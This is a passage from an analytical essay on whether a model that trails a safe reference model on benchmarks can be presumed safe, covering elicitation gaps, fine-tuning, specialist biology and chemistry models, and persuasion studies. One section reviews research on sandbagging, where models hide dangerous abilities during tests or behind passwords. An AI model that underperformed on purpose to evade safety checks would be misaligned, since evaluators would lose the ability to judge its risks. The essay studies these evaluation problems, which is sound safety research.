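In a true reversal, both models take the same test of a dangerous skill, and the generally weaker one does better by more than chance would explain. None of the three cases fully meets this standard. Opus 5 comes closest, since it took the same biology tests as Mythos 5 and did better on several. But its virology lead was small, and its score on Anthropic's general index was no lower than Mythos 5's. The case better illustrates a company calling a model weaker when the benchmarks did not clearly show that. Including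 hazard tests among the benchmarks was enough to show that premise 2 fails here.

Fort's small models belong in a different group because they did well on only part of a dangerous task. Some beat larger commercial models at judging code, but this did not make them better at carrying out an attack. A lead on one step can still be dangerous if that step is what holds an attacker back. Someone who already knows how to exploit flaws might need only a cheap way to find them, while a beginner would also need help with the later steps. Premise 4 may therefore fail for particular attackers even when it holds for complete attacks.

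In the self-copying studies, nobody had tested the stronger reference models on the same skill. This leaves a gap in premise 1, which can be fixed by testing the reference before using it to judge weaker models. Even if the reference proved safe, the weaker models would still have copied themselves, but the test would show whether the ranking was wrong or only the belief that the reference was safe.

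None of these cases is a clear reversal, which is mild evidence for the dominance inference. The evidence would be stronger if developers regularly gave weaker models the most demanding tests, instead of skipping those tests as Anthropic did with Opus 5.

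## Elicitation gaps

In the self-copying studies, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models may have looked less capable than they were because the companies' tests did not draw out everything they could do. Premise 3, that the scores show each model at its best, is supposed to rule out such errors. A model's elicitation gap is the difference between its measured score and the score it could get with better elicitation. Every model probably has one, so premise 3 is rarely true as written. The dominance inference depends on how the two models' gaps compare.

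### How unequal gaps reverse the order

In this invented case, the candidate scores 10 points below the reference on a test of a hazardous skill, but better elicitation methods would raise its score much more than the reference's.

| | Measured score | Elicitation gap | Best attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Candidate model | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The candidate looks weaker and is really stronger. If the danger threshold is 78, the reference is safe and the candidate is not.

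The order reverses whenever the candidate's gap exceeds the reference's by more than the reference's measured lead. Here the gaps differ by 15 points and the lead is 10. Even if both models are tested well, the order can reverse when their scores are close. With gaps of 4 points for the candidate and 1 for the reference, a candidate that trailed by 2 would be the more capable model. The comparison is therefore reliable only if the two gaps are about the same size or the candidate's is smaller.

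If both models have the same elicitation gap, their ranking doesn't change, but both may still be unsafe. For example, if the models scored 60 and 70 and both gaps were 20 points, they could reach 80 and 90. The reference model would still be stronger, but both would be over the threshold of 78. A company that had called the reference safe because it scored 70 would be wrong about both models.

Companies that use this inference tend to leave a larger elicitation gap for the weaker model than for the safe one, which is the more dangerous way for the gaps to differ. A company may spend weeks working out how to get the best performance from its flagship model, then run only quick benchmarks on a weaker model, because it made the comparison to save effort.

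### The ARC-AGI-3 reversal

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, the test set-up determined which of two leading models appeared weaker. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the scores below. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

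| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Set-up adapted to the developer's models (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

ARC Prize does not state which set-up produced Fable's 97.7%, but its figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapted score, so Fable's is very probably an adapted score too.

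If Fable is the reference and Astra is the candidate, the standard scores would show Astra to be about 11 points weaker. The adapted set-up raised Astra's score by 13 points more than Fable's, putting Astra 2 points ahead. Scores this close to the maximum hardly separate the models, so they are poor evidence that Astra is better. But they do show that the standard set-up caused most of the 11-point deficit.

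The two set-ups differ in what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize reports both because the standard set-up shows how models compare under one minimal interface, and the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

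Two models can have different elicitation gaps on the same test. Identical test conditions can therefore make a safety comparison misleading, because customers and attackers will use each model with whatever setup suits it best.

In July, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Opus 5, then the highest score on the benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then ran Sol in its own set-up and said it had beaten Opus 5. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the lower official score to software that discarded Sol's reasoning and the older part of its history, both of which OpenAI trains its models to keep. ARC Prize replied that it excludes developers' special settings from its official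 scores to keep the comparison fair.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, and ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting because it was short of time. A developer has a strong incentive to find and publicise a flaw in testing that makes its new model look weak in a contest, but it doesn't have that incentive when a low score excuses the model from safety tests.

### What better prompts and tools can add

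A finished model can improve a lot without being retrained from scratch. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares many ways of doing this by expressing each gain in terms of training computation. If a model trained with computation C reaches some score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the computation would.

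Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20. The table gives four examples.

| Technique | Gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
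| Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

The second row describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. With its tools, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A company that had tested the smaller model without tools could have ranked it below GPT-3 and used GPT-3 as the reference, but that ranking would no longer have held once the smaller model had a calculator and a search engine.

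Davidson and colleagues worked only from other researchers' published results, often had only enough data to set a lower limit, and put little weight on any single figure. The gains are also limited to certain tasks. A calculator, for example, doesn't improve a model's chemistry. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the same techniques would probably add less today.

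One of their observations supports the dominance inference. Step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, and many techniques work only once a model is large enough. If this pattern is general, the stronger reference will usually have the larger elicitation gap, and crude testing will understate its lead. The pattern may not hold near the top of a benchmark, where a strong model has little room to improve. It also would not protect a company from a mistaken inference if the company had already elicited the best performance from the reference but not from the candidate.

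The software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. For example, Fort's file-reviewing program was largely what made small models fairly reliable at telling the flawed FreeBSD code from the repaired version.

### Extra computation at run time

Users can also spend more computation on each task by letting a model reason for longer or try many times. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the adapted set-up, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including with no reasoning.

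Extra reasoning added 45 points in one set-up and about 3 in the other, so its value depended on the software around the model. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort level, with a total of $17,332 instead of $26,098 at the maximum. A company that spends heavily to test its model at the highest setting may still not have found the model's best performance.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI extended a curve fitted to results from its model gpt-oss-120b and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges at least once. Whether these successes should count towards the model's ability depends on the attack. Someone searching published code for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but repeated failures against a live network would probably be noticed. On a multiple-choice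 biology test, having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its score.

### Cheap further training

Attackers who can alter a model have more options. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested how much someone could improve a hacking agent without outside help, using eight hours of computing on a single H100 (a common AI chip). On InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises, the agent's performance rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. An improvement of that size would take an agent from solving half the exercises to solving over 70%.

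Almost anyone can get eight hours of computing, and this gain is larger than most score differences between neighbouring models. But the exercises are much easier than a real attack, and the same budget might improve the reference model by as much.

Removing refusals can open an even larger gap. One of OpenAI's tests asks free-form questions about making biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI trained a private copy to answer and to do better at biology, the copy scored higher than the experts. The zero accurately reflected the released model's behavior but was almost useless as a measure of its capability. A company that compared the released version with any model that answered the questions would have found gpt-oss weaker, but this would not have shown that gpt-oss was safe, because anyone can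 download and retrain it.

### Models that hide an ability

These gaps all arise because testers do too little. A model could also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer trying to avoid restrictions might train a model to sandbag, or a model might do it after learning that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to consequences it would rather avoid.

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when prompted to, do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. These models also hid knowledge on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that was not used in that training.

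This kind of selective hiding is a serious problem for the dominance inference. Adding hazard tests to the set of benchmarks B was the best way to catch a generally weak model with one strong dangerous skill, but if the model hides that skill, it will score lower than the safe model on those tests too. Low scores can't establish that a model is too weak to deceive its testers, because a model that is hiding its abilities would also score low. And if someone has trained the model to underperform, it can hide the skill without being clever.

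Further training is the most effective known way to recover a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless they were given a password. Training on a few good examples of the task often restored the full ability. Training on one hidden skill sometimes restored others, even those locked with a different password.

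Prompting is less dependable. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompts still worked on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a programming task. A quick comparison usually relies on prompts alone, so it would miss that hidden programming ability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions (sandbagging), and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Studying the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and methods that examined a model's internal workings looked promising at first but also proved unreliable. Training worked much better, and a single correct example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance.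 But training sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Those false alarms hardly matter for comparing models. If a little training raises the candidate's score from 60 to 80, the company should compare 80 with the reference's score, and it doesn't need to know why the first score was too low.

Researchers deliberately trained all of these models to underperform, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently to elicitation training. This training also works best when testers can supply correct examples, or at least recognise a correct answer. They can do this for a routine hacking exercise, but there may be nobody who can recognise a good design for a new biological weapon, and testers shouldn't want to produce a set of correct examples.

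### Training the candidate to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss provides the best available fix for the comparison. OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as it could in biology and hacking before comparing it with o3, rather than assuming that the model's score showed its best performance. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the level in its safety framework at which, for example, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

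The study assumed an attacker with expertise in training models and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Meta assumed a much weaker, non-expert attacker for Code World Model. OpenAI used the same training methods as for its own reasoning models.

For biology, OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, so that refusals would not distort the result. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge, a lead well within the noise, and lower on the other three in-house tests. Across four more tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two were about equal on average. The trained model was therefore not weaker than o3 on every test.

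In hacking, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. Training on 264 challenges improved gpt-oss's results on professional-level problems only slightly, within the margin of error. Further methods added no more than four percentage points. Most of the remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on good approaches too early. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Those zeros can't show which model is stronger, but they are direct evidence that none could complete that kind of attack without hints.

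OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after the training.

The method improves on a plain comparison of scores because it tries to close the candidate's elicitation gap without changing the reference's. In the hypothetical example, full elicitation would raise the candidate from 60 to 80, above the reference's measured 70, and the candidate would correctly fail the comparison. But the method depends on how well evaluators elicit the candidate's abilities. If they recovered only half of the missing 20 points, the candidate would tie the reference at 70 and pass.

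Specialised training may also raise test scores more than it raises real skill, but only the candidate had this training, so any such error makes the comparison more cautious.

The hacking results are fairly reassuring about the size of elicitation gaps in general. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work with tools, and a determined effort to get better results from it gained little. The Princeton agent improved much more on a far smaller budget, perhaps because it started with more room for improvement. If recent models mostly resemble gpt-oss, a ten-point lead in hacking would usually remain after better elicitation. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a reason not to rely on this, since one change of set-up in 2026 raised the score of one of the strongest models by 30 points.

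### What the gpt-oss comparison leaves open

Someone may find a better elicitation method after the release. A company can retest a model on its own servers, add filters or withdraw access. It can do none of these things once people have downloaded the parameters, so the comparison has to hold against every method discovered while copies are in use. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, with protections starting at a level of ability below the one currently thought dangerous.

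OpenAI's list of what it may have missed gives some idea of how large the buffer should be. Its training sets were small and had gaps, its software was simple, and it did not try systems in which several copies of a model divide the work. It had also filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, and an attacker might put it back.

OpenAI looked for signs of that last problem by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had included about twice as much biology from certain sources. After similar further training, the two did about equally well in biology. This suggests that restoring the missing data would not bring a quick improvement, but OpenAI did not restore it to test this.

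The margin for error in biology may have been small. The trained gpt-oss was roughly level with o3, and by then OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. A better elicitation method would probably improve o3 too, so gpt-oss might remain weaker. But OpenAI based its verdict on what o3 could do in 2025, and a method that improved both models could take both over the High threshold without changing their order.

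The tests were also limited, since most were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack and some had margins of error several points wide. OpenAI acknowledges that scores leave out things that affect risk, such as how easy a model is to run and how often it makes things up.

The repaired comparison saves much less work than the original was meant to, because a company must first test the candidate harder than companies test most models. OpenAI had to gather specialist data, train two dangerous versions of the model and run a full set of hazard tests. The reference model was still useful. It isn't obvious what a score on a biology quiz implies about real attacks, and a model whose safety has already been judged helps interpret that score. This could spare a company some of the slow work with human participants.

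### What the EU code requires

The EU code comes closer to this approach than its phrase "light-weight benchmarks" suggests, because those benchmarks must meet its ordinary standard of elicitation. Samwald and colleagues set that standard in Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter, which requires state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risks of drawing out too little of what the model can do and of deception by the model during the test, such as sandbagging. The methods they suggest include prompting, further training, and adjusting run-time computation, tools and the software around the model.

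The appendix also requires testers to at least match the elicitation skill of likely attackers. Their tests must also at least match how the company expects people to use the model, including the software and tools it plans to combine with the model or that similar models already use.

For a safety comparison, the second minimum would have settled the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's own products keep a model's reasoning and condense long histories, so a test that did neither would not match expected use, even if it were fair as a contest. The first minimum would often require further training for a downloadable model, because attackers can retrain it. For a model behind an interface that does not allow retraining, better prompts and tools might be enough, unless the scenario includes theft of the parameters.

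Appendix 3.2 applies to each model separately and does not require the two elicitation gaps to be similar. A company could meet the standard for the reference in January and for the candidate in June, using different tools and different amounts of effort. If methods improved in between, the company would elicit the candidate's capabilities more fully than the reference's, and the comparison would err on the side of caution. If the company had spent five months learning how to get the most from the reference and had only just started on the candidate, the comparison would make the candidate look weaker relative to the reference than it is.

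The code generally requires a safety margin for measurement error, which could cover this difference, but Samwald and colleagues do not say how large the margin should be or mention unequal elicitation as a reason for it. A simple addition would be to require the company to put at least as much elicitation effort into the candidate as into the reference, and to report both. A stricter company could copy OpenAI and compare the candidate's best score after further training with the reference's ordinary score.

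## Narrow specialist models

Better elicitation does not help if the benchmarks in B miss the candidate's one strong skill. The clearest case is a specialist model, trained for a single domain such as chess, drug molecules or DNA. A specialist may score near zero on general benchmarks, or be unable to take them because it doesn't work with ordinary text.

A chess engine is the simplest example. Every language model beats it on every language benchmark, because the engine can't process the questions. But a top engine at full strength beats every language model at chess, as long as the language model can't run an engine. If B contains only language benchmarks, the engine is better than the reference at chess without scoring higher on anything in B, which premise 4 rules out.

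Whether premise 2 holds depends on how we record a test that a model cannot take. If the engine gets a zero, the reference dominates it as completely as possible, and the inference leads to the absurd conclusion that the engine plays no better than the reference. If the score is left missing, the two models can't be compared on that benchmark, so dominance is not established. Leaving the score missing is more sensible, because being unable to read an exam is no evidence about a skill the exam doesn't test.

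The bell-curve model of general ability also fails here. Suppose a hazardous skill has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. The reference model is one standard deviation above average in general ability, with no skill-specific advantage, and the candidate is three below average. To match the reference, the candidate would need a skill-specific advantage of more than eight standard deviations, which has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion under a bell curve. Chess engines have advantages like this because their developers worked only on chess. Researchers estimated the correlations by comparing language models with one another, so the figures don't apply to other kinds of models.

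### Drug molecules and DNA

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described a similar case with a real hazard in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their company used a model that proposed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. As a demonstration, they had it search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 that met their threshold for predicted toxicity, including known chemical weapons. The team made none of them, so the toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules. Still, this model would have ranked below the weakest chatbot on a general benchmark.

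By 2026, developers were also building language models for this kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-science model that OpenAI evaluated on medicinal chemistry and genomics. OpenAI ran separate hazard tests on the model and used "trust-based access" rather than relying only on a comparison with its general models.

Biology has many specialist models. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues define AI-enabled biological tools as narrow but highly capable tools trained on biological data. One of the best known is Evo 2, which was trained on 9 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA), according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left viruses that can infect human cells out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* says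 this made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when someone prompted it for the missing viruses, it produced only random DNA.

Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, so *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the protection from filtering its training data would last. After modest training on some viruses, the model also did better on close relatives it had not seen. It improved much less on more distant groups, and in one of two tests the improvement was not significant. It also got better at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still weak but much closer to the results of models trained on unfiltered data.

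Filtering the data therefore gives some protection. A determined user can undo part of it, and a hazard test of the released model would not detect this. Like unlearning, filtering makes a model a poor reference, because a smaller genome model trained on unfiltered data could be worse than Evo 2 at genomics in general but better with human viruses.

Developers of other specialist models defend them in different ways. *Protein Set Transformer* argues that a model of viral proteins poses little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* covers models whose training data do include human pathogens, but argues that they pose much less risk than Evo because they produce numerical descriptions of proteins for analysis, not new sequences. Both arguments rest on what a model learned or what it can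 produce, which are the right things to examine, rather than on its general ability.

Models are getting better at designing whole genomes. *From prompts to genomes* notes that they have produced working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, but warns that a plausible DNA sequence may not work as a genome, since a genome has to copy itself and suit its host. High scores on predicting DNA sequences could therefore overstate a genome model's danger, just as low scores on general benchmarks could understate it.

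In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, explains that the index assesses tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. None of these measures general ability. The index does not name the tools that reached its final assessment, which avoids advertising them to attackers but prevents outsiders from checking individual ratings. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, calls biological design tools a different "threat surface" from language models. RAND has since started a follow-up project, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

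### A small model made more persuasive

A weak general model can also become unusually good at one thing through narrow training. The largest tests of this are on persuasion, which is relevant to mass manipulation, one of the EU code's four risks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group.

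| Model | Estimated training computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | about 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a second model choosing its replies | 0.02 | about 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

Larger models were generally more persuasive. Across all models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, the three points that Llama gained would require nearly 80 times as much computation. The improvement made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much computation.

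The gain came from a second model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model chose the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues also retrained Llama and a larger Llama model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this added only 0.26 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

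The improved persuader was therefore a small open model combined with a specialised version of a frontier model. It is a weaker example of a small model catching up by itself, but a good example of an elicitation gap, because Llama could already write more persuasive replies than it usually gave and the selector picked them out. In 2025 the selector depended on OpenAI's training service. An attacker could probably now build one from an open model, since the best open models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

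The two versions of GPT-4o may be a bigger problem for premise 4. They were thought to be the same size, but in a direct comparison the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the 3.19 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 by more than chance would explain, although both were thought to be larger. This is close to a true reversal, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave all the models the same test. But they ranked the models by training computation, not by benchmark scores, and a larger model need not score higher on every benchmark.

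It is less clear how dangerous a few extra points of persuasion are. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that models can now beat skilled people at persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and people might not otherwise choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. A manipulation campaign also has to find an audience and keep running. Anthropic found that a version of Claude Opus 5 without refusals was still well below the level needed to run an influence campaign by itself. A small model could therefore match a frontier model at persuading one person without matching it at manipulating a whole population.

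### Comparing only similar models

A defender can fairly reply that the inference was meant for general models of similar design, not for judging a chess engine by language benchmarks. The EU code includes this limit, since one of its three conditions requires a company to consider known differences in design and capabilities, including architecture, between the candidate and the reference.

This is a good answer for chess engines, Evo 2 and the 2022 drug model. Their inputs, outputs and training data differ from a language model's, so they would clearly fail the condition. The inference also remains useful under this restriction, because companies mostly want to use it to compare their own language models with each other.

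Similar architecture is not enough, however. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small GPT model specialised for work with proteins. Its design is presumably close to that of an ordinary language model, and the important difference is its training. OpenAI would know about that difference, so the code's condition should cover it. The condition would not cover narrow training that somebody else adds after downloading a model, unless the model's developer had foreseen it.

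A company may also create a difference without knowing it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it may not have known that the new version would be much more persuasive. The condition works well when a developer deliberately builds a specialist, but is less reliable when a narrow skill is a side effect of other training. Testing the skill directly would be better protection.

Comparing specialists only with other specialists might also repair the inference. OpenAI found that larger protein models trained on more data improved predictably on protein benchmarks, which suggests that protein modelling has something like a general ability of its own. If so, a protein model that scores below a safe one on many protein benchmarks is probably less dangerous too. But OpenAI also warned that computer tests of protein models often have limited value, because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more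 useful in the real world.

Excluding specialist models from the inference leaves a gap in regulation. The EU code covers general-purpose models, so a model that handles only DNA may fall outside it. Its developer could not skip an assessment by comparing the model with a language model, but might not have to do one at all. Manlangit and colleagues argue more broadly that existing governance frameworks are not well designed for the risks of biological tools. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that secret training data can make a biological model's abilities hard for outsiders to judge.

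### General models that do specialist work

General models have begun to do some of this work themselves. In Anthropic's virus-shell test, Claude Opus 5 was better than ESM-2, a specialist protein model, at predicting which altered shells would assemble. Opus 5 used only reasoning, without a protein model or any training examples. But Anthropic describes its use of ESM-2 as "naive", and a biologist who adapted ESM-2 to the task could probably get better predictions from it.

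In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 attached to their targets.

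Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a different approach, in which Claude models planned the work and ran public specialist models. Of the 1,320 resulting designs, 354 were successful, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. The table also includes the original published result for the specialist design model RFdiffusion and Biohub's reported results for its own specialist, ESMFold2.

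| System | Designs that attached to their targets (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialist models for sequences and selection | 10.9 |
| RFdiffusion, original paper | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, running specialist models | 22.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, running specialist models | 26.7 to 35.1 |
| ESMFold2, small proteins | 36 to 88 |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the targets and methods differed and some targets are much easier than others. Specialist models are still important, since both GPT-6.2 and Claude relied on them, but general models may not need them for much longer. On a computer benchmark in which models design proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of the designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, though laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that lead.

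Anthropic's experiment also produced an exception to premise 4 among its own general models. Mythos Preview succeeded more often overall, but it failed on one difficult drug target for which the weaker Opus 4.8 designed several working proteins. Anthropic did not know why, but said it was unsurprising for a less capable model to be ahead in a specific area. One target out of 15 is weak evidence about dangerous skills. Still, Anthropic had earlier used Mythos Preview as an upper bound on Opus 4.8's capabilities, and this result shows that such a bound need not hold for every task.

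As general models improve, the dominance inference becomes somewhat more useful for specialist models. If a general model beats a protein specialist on a wide range of protein tests, a company can add those tests to B so that the comparison covers the specialist's main skill. If the general model is also well below the danger threshold, this is good evidence that the specialist is too, at least for the skills tested.

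But a general model may be safe only because of safeguards that the specialist lacks. Because people could misuse protein design, Anthropic does not make it generally available in Claude Fable 5, but anyone can use the specialist models that Claude ran in the experiment.

General models can also make specialist models more dangerous by making them easier to use. Running several protein models well normally takes an expert days or weeks, but Claude did it with almost no human help. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with OpenAI's biological filters off, could run protein-design workflows and reproduce published biological AI tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses on biological tools that help with design or experimental planning, especially when general AI agents use them.

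A general model and a specialist could each be below a danger threshold alone but above it together, if one supplies the planning and the other the technical skill. Comparing each separately with a safe model would miss this, so evaluators would have to test the two together. They might also have to repeat the test when a new general model is released, because it can make an old specialist more dangerous even if the specialist hasn't changed.
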